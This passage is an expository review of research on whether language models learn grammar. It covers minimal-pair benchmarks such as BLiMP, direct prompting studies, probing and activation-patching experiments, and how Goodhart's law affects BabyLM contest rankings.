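If both sentences express the same message, P(m) cancels when we divide one sentence's probability by the other's, and the ratio depends only on the error. Otherwise, a more likely message can outweigh an error. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", probably because people rarely talk about several moons. The fair comparison is with "The moon emerges", because "The moon emerge" is most likely a faulty version of that sentence, so this result doesn't show that GPT-2 ignores agreement.

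### Why pairs can work when a cut-off fails

Suppose speakers make an error 1% of the time and there are ten possible errors. The table uses invented probabilities for two messages, one 10,000 times rarer than the other.

| Probability of the message | Correct sentence | Sentence with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | The dog sleeps: 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ | The dog sleep: 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | The tortoise yawns: 9.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | The tortoise yawn: 1.0 × 10⁻¹³ |

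In each row the correct sentence is 990 times as probable as its partner, so a model with these probabilities scores 100% on pairs. But "The dog sleep" is about ten times as probable as "The tortoise yawns", so any cut-off low enough to accept "The tortoise yawns" also accepts "The dog sleep". The best cut-off therefore classifies only three of the four sentences correctly. With ten messages, each 10,000 times rarer than the one before, the model would still score 100% on pairs, but the best cut-off would classify only 11 of the 20 sentences correctly, or 55%.

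No model can completely avoid this problem with whole-sentence probabilities. The probabilities of all possible sentences add up to 1, so at most a million sentences can each have a probability of one in a million or more. If a model gives an ungrammatical sentence that probability, all but at most a million grammatical sentences must be less probable than it. Hu and colleagues point out that in a language with no limit on sentence length, there are infinitely many of these less probable grammatical sentences.

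They also find it puzzling that models almost always write grammatical sentences but give grammatical and ungrammatical ones such similar probabilities. The example shows how both can be true. A model writing sentences with those probabilities would make an error only 1% of the time, because errors are improbable as a group, though some are more probable than many correct sentences.

### Three predictions

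Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from their account:

1. Across minimal pairs, the log probabilities of the two sentences should rise and fall together, because both depend on the same message.
2. The difference in log probability within a pair should match the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences.
3. Without pairing, probability may separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly.

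They tested these on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, nearly all from BLiMP and similar benchmarks. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, and the Chinese models came from the same two families.

The first prediction held for every dataset, and the correlation generally weakened as the two sentences became less similar in meaning. This only weakly supports the account, because two sentences that share nearly all their words would have similar probabilities under almost any theory, including one in which the model knows only word sequences.

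The second prediction is a better test because it involves human judgments. The researchers used about 2,100 sentence pairs from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a textbook of Chinese syntax. People had already rated each sentence on a seven-point scale. The researchers first dropped the quarter of pairs whose sentences differed most. One of the original English pairs, for example, paired a sentence about apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". In both languages, pairs with larger differences in probability tended to have larger differences in rating. In English this link was weaker for pairs less similar in meaning, as the account predicts, but the Chinese results did not clearly show this.

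For the third prediction, the researchers pooled sentences from five English sources and calculated the chance that a random grammatical sentence would score higher than a random ungrammatical one. Guessing gives 0.5. They tried plain log probability and four corrections for sentence length or word frequency, including SLOR, and none of the five measures got above 0.75. The same models were right on about 80% of the pairs.

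Wang and colleagues report a clearer contrast, because they scored the same Dutch sentences both ways, using log probability averaged over sentence length.

| Model | Accuracy on pairs | Chance that a random grammatical sentence beats a random ungrammatical one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.86 | 0.63 |

Poor separation is therefore not evidence that a model lacks grammar, because a model that made no errors on pairs could still show poor separation. By the same reasoning, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues may have found uneven scores among LI-Adger sentences with the same structure partly because the sentences convey different messages.

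Hu and colleagues' argument shows that a well-matched pair removes the effect of meaning, but a model can still score highly on such pairs without having learned grammar. Shortcuts such as matching a verb to the first noun can favour the correct sentence even when the two sentences don't differ in meaning. Many BLiMP pairs are also not well matched. "Robert has saluted" and "Robert has gone to" express quite different messages, so by this account a model can get the pair wrong even if it has learned the rule.

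### Grammatical errors and cold laptops

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025), Leivada, Montero and colleagues tested whether low probability is specific to bad grammar. They took 50 ordinary sentences and altered the end of each in four ways.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| None | John was craving a glass of cold water |
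| Less common phrase | ...a glass of cold beer |
| Ungrammatical | ...a glass of water cold |
| Odd but possible | ...a glass of cold tears |
| Nonsensical | ...a glass of cold laptops |

If probability reflects grammar above all, models should give "water cold" the lowest probability. All eight models tested did give it a much lower probability than "cold beer", but they gave "cold laptops" a lower one still. Seven showed no reliable difference between "water cold" and "cold tears", and the eighth gave "cold tears" the lower probability. The comparison may slightly favour the ungrammatical sentences, since they reuse the original words while the odd ones introduce a new noun that does not fit. Even so, the result shows that we cannot infer from a low probability alone that a sentence is ungrammatical.

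Leivada and colleagues also conclude that pairs differing only in grammar will make probability look like a measure of grammar, even though other things affect probability too. They compare the minimal-pair method to judging from a diner's face whether a dish has too much salt. If the experiment includes only salty and unsalty dishes, the diner's disgust will match the salt, but too much oregano can also cause disgust.

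An experiment that changes only the salt shows that the diner can taste salt, but not that the diner could name salt as the problem. Likewise, a model that consistently prefers the grammatical sentence in well-matched pairs is sensitive to whatever separates them, but this doesn't show that it keeps grammatical errors apart from other kinds of oddity. Leivada and colleagues' results count against using probability to show that it does. Testing whether models make the distinction internally requires studies of their internal representations.

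### Asking the model

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a sentence is grammatical, as linguists do with people. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight phenomena. They asked each model about every sentence ten times, which gave 800 answers per model.

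| Model | Correct (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Correct on grammatical sentences (%) | Correct on ungrammatical sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69 | 49 |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 55.6 | 89.1 | 95 | 16 |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82 | 32 |

*The last two columns follow from the first two, since half the sentences were grammatical.*

The second model scored very well on grammatical sentences only because it said yes to nearly everything. The researchers also estimated that a model's answer differed from its previous answer about the same sentence between 18% and 26% of the time. Eighty people who judged the same sentences did far better than the models on the ungrammatical ones and, unlike the models, became more consistent with repetition. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

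Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy argued the same year that such questions understate what a model knows. To answer correctly, a model needs to know the grammar, what "grammatically correct" means, and how to answer a question truthfully. A model whose training text never contained the word "grammatical" could know English well and still fail.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, then retested the two GPT-3 models on the same eight phenomena. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a second that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. Both models scored at or near 100% on everything except centre-embedding. People also did badly on centre-embedding in the original experiment, where 47.1% of their judgments were correct. Since the models were the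 same, the change of method explains why models that performed near chance when asked directly gave the right sentence the higher probability almost every time.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely but made people press one of two keys. They gave the models the same two-way choice and added GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The preference for "yes" disappeared in every model except the older GPT-3. Both GPT-3 models stayed near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often than people did. But some labels were doubtful. 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had labelled ungrammatical.

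### One sentence or two?

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the retest had given models an easier task. People had judged one sentence at a time, whereas the models had the correct sentence and its faulty partner side by side. The researchers looked for the single probability cut-off that best sorted the same sentences into correct and faulty. It classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for one GPT-3 model and 58% for the other, about what the models had scored when asked directly.

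They also questioned the coding of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers. The models were supposed to answer C for correct or N for incorrect, but one answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", which Hu and colleagues counted as a correct answer. This weakens the claim that those models beat people, though the reply gives no figure for how many answers were like this.

The complaint about pairs is a fair criticism of that comparison. A person who knows English can reject "Apple ate I an" without seeing a better version, and success on pairs doesn't show that a model can do this. The complaint applies less to BLiMP, whose human judges also chose between two sentences. Applying a probability cut-off to a model is not equivalent to asking a person to judge a sentence, because the person does not just report how likely the sentence is. As the dog and tortoise example shows, a cut-off can misclassify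 sentences even if the model ranks every pair correctly.

In their 2026 paper, Hu and colleagues add that a fair test has to suit what it is testing, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence by whether it can solve a Rubik's cube. Dentella and colleagues had already warned that if defenders may reject any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no result could count against the claim that models know grammar. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because models can fail them. The seven recent models, for example, averaged 24.7% on filler–gap pairs with a missing object, although the scoring method may explain some of that failure.

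### Newer models answer better

The models in this exchange are now old, but the same gap between methods appeared in the next generation. In *BLiMP-NL*, Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025), who built the Dutch benchmark that Wang and colleagues used, report that three Dutch chat models based on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B scored between 58% and 68% when prompted. One of them, GEITje 7B ultra, scored 58% when prompted but 91% by probability.

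Leading models now answer direct questions about grammar much better than models did in 2023, when their answers were near chance. Tang and Qu used three commercial models to check benchmark items. These models agreed with the majority of human judges on over 90% of English pairs when they chose between two sentences, and on over 80% when they rated each sentence separately.

Hu and Levy's argument applies to small and early models. Direct questions understated what those models knew, because the models were bad at answering questions. But for several of the larger recent models that White and Arase tested, direct questions gave higher scores than probabilities did, so researchers can no longer assume that the probability score is the better estimate of what a model knows.

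Good answers to direct questions are hard to interpret for a different reason, because a model can apply whichever standard the question suggests. In *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and 120 people rate seven sentences that linguists use as hard cases. People's average ratings conflicted with the linguists' labels on six of the seven. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.60 when the question was neutral, and at 0.89 when the prompt told the model to answer as a linguist who studies language use. When told to answer as an expert in generative syntax, Chomsky's school, GPT-4o instead agreed with the linguists' labels on five of the seven, as did GPT-5.1.

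Seven sentences are too few to measure accuracy, but the change in GPT-4o's answers affects how we should interpret them. GPT-4o may have learned what each kind of linguist says about such sentences, which is knowledge about grammar rather than the knowledge a speaker uses. People who have studied syntax also have both kinds of knowledge, and they judge sentences differently from people who haven't.

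### Degrees of acceptability

Labeling a sentence right or wrong doesn't show how bad it is. To measure this, Suijkerbuijk and colleagues had Dutch speakers rate sentences from BLiMP-NL, which has 84 paradigms in 22 groups. The speakers rated nine hand-written pairs from each paradigm on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 7 ("very good"). Nobody saw both sentences of a pair, so each sentence was judged on its own. The grammatical sentences received about 20 ratings each and the ungrammatical ones about 10.

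People preferred the grammatical sentences in all 22 groups, but by very different amounts. Group averages ranged from about 2 to 6 for ungrammatical sentences and from about 4 to 7 for grammatical ones. An error in one part of Dutch grammar can therefore sound better than a correct sentence in another. Any single cut-off on these averages would misclassify some groups, so a cut-off can fail for people's ratings as well as for models' probabilities.

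The smallest difference was for parasitic gaps, in sentences like the Dutch for "Which books did Joris put away without inspecting them?" The benchmark labels the version without "them" ungrammatical, but speakers rated it almost as high. Language models also did far worse on this group than on any other. The researchers suggest that the "ungrammatical" version may be acceptable Dutch and recommend leaving the group out. A low score here partly reflects the models' agreement with speakers, as with BLiMP's disputed labels.

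The ratings also allow a stricter test of models. A Dutch version of GPT-2 large chose the right sentence in 92% of pairs. Its SLOR scores correlated positively with the ratings of single sentences, but only very weakly among ungrammatical sentences, so they were a poor guide to how bad people found those sentences. Across the 22 groups, the correlation between the model's average preference and people's was 0.49.

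Suijkerbuijk and colleagues take the weak correlation as a sign that models have not learned the rules in full detail. The correlation could also be weak because averages of ten ratings are noisy, or because ratings and probabilities reflect different properties of the sentences. If every ungrammatical sentence contains one error, the account with messages and errors implies that these sentences' probabilities differ mainly because of their messages, while people may be rating how serious the error is.

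They also criticise a result from the 2024 retest, in which the difference in surprisal between two paired sentences correlated strongly with how often people accepted one of them (−0.74 and −0.67 for the two GPT-3 models). People had seen only that sentence, so their judgment could not have depended on its partner. When Suijkerbuijk and colleagues copied this method, they got a correlation of 0.68, higher than with any of their own methods. The difference is usually positive for one kind of sentence and negative for the other, so it largely reveals the correct label, which inflates the correlation. The 2026 paper avoids this by comparing differences between paired sentences for both models and people.

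Models can predict ratings of single sentences reasonably well if researchers first correct the probabilities. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the best recurrent network reached a correlation of 0.53 with average human ratings. It also describes later ones in which BERT and XLNet, which use the words on both sides of each position, reached 0.70 to 0.74. A correlation of 0.7 accounts for about half of the variation in people's ratings, so the corrected probabilities are related to acceptability but don't fully explain it.

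### The case that models know grammar

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues give the best-known defence of models' grammatical ability in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). They distinguish *formal competence*, knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from *functional competence*, the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, facts and social understanding. They argue that large models have largely achieved formal competence but not functional competence. On this view, a model that writes a well-formed but foolish paragraph has a problem with functional competence rather than grammar.

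Richard Futrell and Mahowald extended the argument to linguistics in 2025. They hold that language models are working examples of how a system can learn grammar from use and treat it as a matter of degree, but not replacements for linguistic theory. If they are right, Katzir's objection is weaker, because a theory in which grammar is partly statistical does not require likelihood and grammaticality to be completely separate. Such a theory also predicts that speakers will disagree about borderline sentences.

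Leivada, Montero and colleagues argue that their experiment counts against the first position. They say that models with full formal competence and no functional competence should not assign "cold tears" an unusually low probability, since the phrase is grammatical. But the distinction between the two competences does not imply this, because a model can be poor at using knowledge of the world and still have learned from text that people drink water and not tears.

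Failures within grammar are a more serious problem for the position. Supporters can point to near-perfect results on agreement, the retest of the eight phenomena, and centre-embedding, which is hard for both models and people. But "largely" allows for exceptions, which include filler–gap constructions, some island rules and the parasitic gaps that Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested in English.

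## Evidence from inside the models

Two models can give the same answers to every test sentence even if one follows the grammatical rule and the other uses a shortcut. A tester can write sentences to tell them apart, but usually only after thinking of the shortcut. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by studying what a model computes as it produces its answer.

A transformer processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a *hidden state*, which reflects that token and the ones before it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. Researchers can record these numbers and look for patterns, or alter them and see how the model's predictions change.

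This work can support claims of different strength. The weakest is that researchers can decode grammatical information, such as whether a subject is plural, from the model's hidden states. A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to predict words. The strongest is that it uses the information in the way a linguist's rule describes. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, holds that a model represents a property only if its internal states carry information about the property, the model uses that information, and the model can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the last condition.

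### The difference between two averages

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from a model's hidden states. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, its accuracy depends on the type of probe and the examples used to fit it, as well as on the model. A complicated probe might learn to do the task itself. Li and Kim therefore chose one of the simplest available, the *mass-mean probe*, which needs only two averages:

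θ = average state of grammatical sentences − average state of ungrammatical sentences

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers and that we had four sentences to fit the probe.

| Sentence | Hidden state | After subtracting the overall average, (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | (5, 2) | (1, 0) |
| Grammatical | (7, 4) | (3, 2) |
| Ungrammatical | (1, 2) | (−3, 0) |
| Ungrammatical | (3, 0) | (−1, −2) |

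In the last column, the grammatical sentences average (2, 1) and the ungrammatical ones (−2, −1), so θ is (4, 2). To classify a new sentence, we subtract the overall average from its state, multiply each number by the matching number in θ, and add the results. A positive total means "grammatical". A sentence at (6, 1) becomes (2, −1) and has a total of 4 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 6, so the probe classifies it as grammatical. A sentence at (3, 3) becomes (−1, 1) and has a total of −2, so the probe classifies it as ungrammatical.

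Li and Kim applied this to 25 open models from the GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They usually took the last layer's hidden state at the final punctuation mark, which comes after all the words in the sentence. They normally fitted each probe on 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different random samples.

For comparison, they fitted *null probes* on the same sentences with the labels shuffled. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than the null probes, by at least five percentage points. This is a lenient standard, since a probe that is right 56% of the time can pass.

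### What the probes could detect

Li and Kim first fitted probes on LI-Adger, a set of sentences that linguists wrote by hand, and tested them on BLiMP. The probes succeeded on 9 of the 67 paradigms for the smallest model, Pythia-14m, on 63 for the largest, Qwen3-14B, and on at least 27 for each of the others. When the researchers scored the probes on pairs, as BLiMP does, the results ranged from 13.4 points below the usual probability score to 6.9 above it, and larger models tended to do better.

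They also ran the probes on the word before the error. In a pair like "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought those chair", the determiners differ, but the error in the second sentence appears only at *chair*. A probe that could separate the sentences at the determiner would be detecting something other than grammar. The probes could not reliably separate them there, but could at the word where the error appears and at the end of the sentence. This check means little for pairs like "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", because their words are the same before the verb, so their hidden states must be the same too.

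To test transfer between phenomena, Li and Kim fitted a probe on each of 40 BLiMP paradigms and tested each probe on all 40. At the end of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 7.8% for Pythia-14m to 94.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding tests within the same phenomenon lowered the rate by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the probes also picked up something specific to each phenomenon.

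The researchers then looked for transfer between grammar and other properties, using 26 sets of sentences that differ in plausibility, truth, or qualities such as how easy they are to picture.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Grammar | 55.9% |
| Grammar | Plausibility, truth and other properties | 11.2% |
| Plausibility, truth and other properties | Grammar | 11.5% |

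The overlap is small but real. To find out whether it explained the probes' success, Li and Kim removed it. If φ is the direction that separates true sentences from false ones, for example, the part of θ that does not overlap with it is

θ′ = θ − ((θ · φ) ÷ (φ · φ)) × φ

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. In the two-number example, if φ were (0, 1), θ would change from (4, 2) to (4, 0), and both new sentences would keep their classifications. The real probes also worked about as well as before, though smaller models lost more. When the researchers instead removed the average direction of 26 other grammar probes, accuracy fell to chance. Nonsense made little difference either. Probes fitted on plausible sentences were on average only 1.1 points less accurate at finding grammatical errors in implausible ones.

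Li and Kim used a stricter test for probability, fitting probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their material and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would have done badly on new sentences. But average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points for any model. This is good evidence against the objection that models represent only likelihood.

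For the five models with the strongest results, the researchers also fitted probes on English and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. In the two Llama models, these probes did nearly as well as probes fitted on other sentences in the test language, but success rates fell sharply for Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. Even when fitted and tested in the same language, successful probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy in English and 61.4% in the other languages.

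These experiments support the claim about decoding. Li and Kim say they have not shown how a model places a sentence on one side of the boundary or the other, or linked the boundary to any representation of sentence structure. A probe detects how the model classifies a sentence without showing how it reached that classification. For example, a model that matched verbs to the first noun would also register a mismatch in "The cats sleeps", and a probe could detect it just as well.

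### Information that doesn't reach the score

Wang and colleagues fitted a more flexible linear probe without minimal pairs. They took 50,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and old books, then made damaged copies by inserting or deleting up to five words or shuffling five neighbouring words. On BLiMP's pairs, the probes scored between 80% and 88% for six models, compared with 75% to 80% for probabilities. On sentences that differ only in plausibility, the probes did worse than probabilities, as we would expect if they mainly detect grammar.

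The gap on BLiMP varies widely by phenomenon. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Phenomenon | Probability (%) | Probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 62 | 84 |
| Argument structure | 65 | 85 |
| Filler–gap | 67 | 83 |
| Negative polarity items | 71 | 91 |
| Ellipsis | 82 | 74 |
| Anaphor agreement | 99 | 98 |

Gemma's hidden states therefore contain information about filler–gap sentences that its BLiMP score does not show. The model may not use this information when it predicts words. It may also use it in a way that BLiMP's scoring hides, because the score includes the probability of *what* itself, whereas the probe uses only the end of the sentence. Low scores on these paradigms are thus weaker evidence than they seem that a model lacks grammatical knowledge.

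Even when a sentence's structure can be decoded from a model's hidden states, the model does not necessarily do well on grammar tests either. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the hidden states of 32 models to reconstruct a sentence's *parse tree*, the links between words such as a verb and its subject. The probes' accuracy on a model did not reliably predict its BLiMP score. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement showed a significant link. Even that may be a coincidence, because results from a control probe for similarity in word meaning correlated strongly with scores on irregular forms. The lack of a reliable link may be partly due to BLiMP, since its scores also reflect word frequency and shortcuts.

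A direction that separates two classes well can have little effect on what a model does. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, reports that a mass-mean direction separated the cases best but changed the model's behaviour much less than another direction did.

### Three attention heads

To show that a model uses information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes. Ryoma Kumon and Hitomi Yanaka did this in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They studied *attention heads*, the components of a transformer that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

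A full stop can follow "The man knows who the teacher liked", but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object such as *her*. The researchers used a method called *activation patching* to find the components responsible for this difference:

1. Run the model on the sentence with *who* and save the output of each component.
2. Run it on the sentence with *that*, but replace one component's output at one word with the saved version.
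3. Measure how far the prediction shifts from *her* towards a full stop.
4. Repeat this for other components, words and sentences, and in the opposite direction.

The score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. If *her* is eight times as likely as a full stop before the replacement and half as likely afterwards, the odds have changed by a factor of 16 and the score is about 2.8.

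Kumon and Yanaka tested Pythia 1B on seven filler–gap constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the man that the boss scared". In all seven, the same three of the model's 128 attention heads, all in the middle layers, stood out at the verb. These heads also mattered in 20 sentences from real text. A control task, completing "Paris is the capital of", showed a different pattern.

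Kumon and Yanaka found no such shared mechanism for *any* and *ever*. These words need a suitable context, such as a negative or a question, and the model components that mattered varied across the eight contexts tested. They suggest this is because the rule for these words depends on meaning as well as structure. A high average on BLiMP's negative polarity paradigms could therefore reflect several separate abilities.

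They then multiplied the output of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and retested Pythia 1B on BLiMP. With factors above 1, accuracy on each filler–gap paradigm rose, or stayed the same where it was already near its maximum. Accuracy also rose on islands, binding, quantifiers and negative polarity items. On subject–verb agreement, all the improvement came from sentences with a distractor between the subject and the verb. The heads may therefore help with distant relations between words in general.

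A similar change to Gemma 3 1B raised its accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9% on HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another when the words they share are misleading. The gain is small, and guessing would give 50%. The paper reports no comparison with other heads amplified by the same amount, so amplifying other heads might also have produced part of the improvement on either test.

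Even so, the patching results are good evidence that the model uses information about the filler. They also count against the idea that it learned a separate shortcut for each of the seven constructions, since linguists group them together because they all involve a filler. But the full rule also covers islands and parasitic gaps. Heads that only detected an earlier *who* and made a gap more likely in the model's predictions could produce the same patching results, and a model that relied on them could still fail on the parasitic gaps that Lan, Chemla and Katzir tested.

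### Switching units off

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied *units*, the individual numbers in a hidden state. For each BLiMP paradigm and each of seven models, they found the 1% of units that differed most between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. They then disabled these units and measured how much accuracy fell on other pairs from the same paradigm.

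| Change | Fall with selected units (points) | Fall with random units (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1% of units to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Set 1% of units to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 |
| Set 5% of units to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 |

The first row suggests that models depend on the selected units, but in the other rows these units have a much smaller advantage over random ones. Results also varied by model. Setting the selected 1% of units to zero lowered Gemma's score by 20.9 points and DeepSeek's by only 0.8.

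Different kinds of agreement shared more units with one another (15% to 23%) than with other grammatical phenomena (6% to 8%). Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category for these models, as it is for linguists. However, the agreement units also overlapped by 13% with units that responded when the researchers swapped a noun or verb for another word without breaking any rule. This is more than their overlap with other grammatical phenomena, so some agreement units probably respond to unexpected words in general.

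*Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty. Removing internal features associated with ungrammatical sentences made those sentences more probable, as expected. In most cases it also changed the probability of grammatical sentences, often by a similar amount. The study concludes that models contain information about violations, but that its method could not cleanly separate that information from their general representation of a sentence.

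### Traces of the template

Many of these studies used generated sentences to fit their probes or choose their units, so they may have found patterns in the templates instead of grammar. For example, a probe fitted on one of BLiMP's filler–gap paradigms could do well just by distinguishing *that* from *what*.

Shuffling the labels, as Li and Kim did for their null probes, cannot rule this out, because it breaks the link between the labels and the word *that* as thoroughly as the link between the labels and grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a similar check by randomly splitting acceptable sentences into two made-up classes. The units they selected from separate halves of this material overlapped by only 1%, compared with 63% to 95% for the real classes. Both checks show that the results do not come from noise or from features that all the sentences share, but neither would reveal a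 trace found only in the unacceptable sentences.

Kumon and Yanaka found a clear case of overfitting to generated material. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) had studied the same seven constructions in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, using a method that learns a direction in the hidden states and copies the model's position along it from one sentence to another. When Kumon and Yanaka trained this method on sentences from one set of templates and tested it with new templates and vocabulary, it did not generalise. Activation patching, which requires no training, gave consistent results on both sets of sentences. It also supported Boguraev and colleagues' main conclusion that these constructions share a mechanism.

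The LI-Adger experiment addresses the worry more directly. Li and Kim fitted probes on sentences that linguists wrote to illustrate hundreds of different contrasts. These probes couldn't have learned BLiMP's templates, yet they worked on most BLiMP paradigms in the larger models. The signal therefore doesn't depend on the templates. However, this result doesn't show that a probe fitted on generated sentences detects the same signal, and Li and Kim used such probes when they tested for probability, plausibility and transfer from English to other languages.

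Wang and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction: they fitted probes on BLiMP and used them to score the newspaper and book sentences and the damaged copies. For every model, the chance that a random original scored higher than a random damaged sentence was 0.97 or 0.98. Traces of BLiMP's templates could hardly explain this, although missing or scrambled words are much easier to detect than a subtle error. For agreement, Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found that the units selected with BLiMP overlapped more than expected by chance with those selected from other material, including the Wikipedia sentences from 2016.

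Hand-built sentences cannot rule out shortcuts that work throughout English. A probe that responds to any unexpected sequence of words would transfer from LI-Adger to BLiMP without detecting grammar. Li and Kim's probability test makes this explanation less likely. But the test used the probability of whole sentences, which depends heavily on what the sentences are about, so a probe that responds to a single surprising word might still pass.

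## What happens when the benchmark becomes a target

Makers of large general-purpose models have little reason to care about BLiMP, but the BabyLM contest has ranked small language models partly by their BLiMP scores every year since 2023, so its entrants have a reason to raise them. Goodhart's law predicts that this pressure will make the scores less informative.

### Four ways for a target to mislead

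David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated. If a basketball team chooses players by height alone, it will get better players than by choosing at random, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. Similarly, the model with the highest BLiMP score probably knows a lot of grammar and also has some advantage peculiar to BLiMP, such as a tokenizer that happens to suit the benchmark's vocabulary.

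*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A model that scores 80% on BLiMP probably knows more grammar than one that scores 60%. But speakers dispute some of BLiMP's labels, so a model could improve from about 96% to 100% only by becoming less like an English speaker.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Good answers may be longer because they contain more information, but making an answer longer doesn't make it better. In BLiMP's echo-question pairs, where only the unacceptable sentences start with "Wh", training a model to avoid that opening would raise its score without teaching it the rule.

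*Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone manipulates the measure on purpose, for example by putting BLiMP's acceptable sentences into a model's training text. The other mechanisms don't require an intention to cheat, so scores can be misleading even if every team is honest.

### How much better is the winner?

The regressional effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose an entry's score is the contest average plus two parts. One is competence, meaning how much more grammar the model knows than the average entry. The other is a test-specific advantage, which helps on BLiMP and nowhere else. If competence varies between entries with a standard deviation of 3 points and test-specific advantage with one of 2 points, their variances are 9 and 4. For a winner that scores 5 points above average, the expected lead in competence is

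5 × 9 / (9 + 4) ≈ 3.5 points

The other 1.5 points would probably disappear on a different test of the same grammar. The winner's true competence is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points around that estimate. If the runner-up scored 4 points above average, there is only about a 62% chance that the winner knows more grammar than the runner-up.

The calculation assumes that both parts are normally distributed and independent, and that nothing else affects the score. Independence is doubtful, because a skilled team may improve both parts at once. But a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the expected lead in competence only from 3.5 points to 3.2. The spread of the test-specific part matters more. If teams tailoring their models to BLiMP raised its standard deviation from 2 points to 4, a 5-point lead in score would imply an expected lead in competence of only 1.8 points.

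The assumption that errors are normally distributed matters if a few entries have a very large advantage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. If very large errors are common enough, a higher score among the top entries can mean less of the desired quality. For example, if one team in twenty trained its model on BLiMP's templates and gained 15 points, that team would almost certainly win, but we would have no reason to expect its model to know more grammar than the others.

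### The BabyLM contest

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest, held in 2023. Its organisers wanted to learn how a model could acquire language from as little text as a person does. One track allowed 100 million words of training text, roughly as much as a person hears in childhood, and another allowed 10 million. Models in both had to learn from text the organisers supplied. A third track also allowed other material, such as images or sound.

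BLiMP and a supplement to it made up half of the overall score. Language-understanding tasks made up 30%, and a test of whether models prefer grammatical rules to surface patterns made up 20%. Teams submitted 162 models. The table shows the BLiMP scores of the winners of the two main tracks. For 2025, it shows the winners on language tasks, because the organisers gave a separate award that year for resemblance to people.

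| Year | Winner, 10 million words | BLiMP (%) | Winner, 100 million words | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | ELC-BERT | 80 | ELC-BERT | 85 |
| 2024 | GPT-BERT | 81 | GPT-BERT | 86 |
| 2025 | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 71 | Simple Diffusion | 77 |

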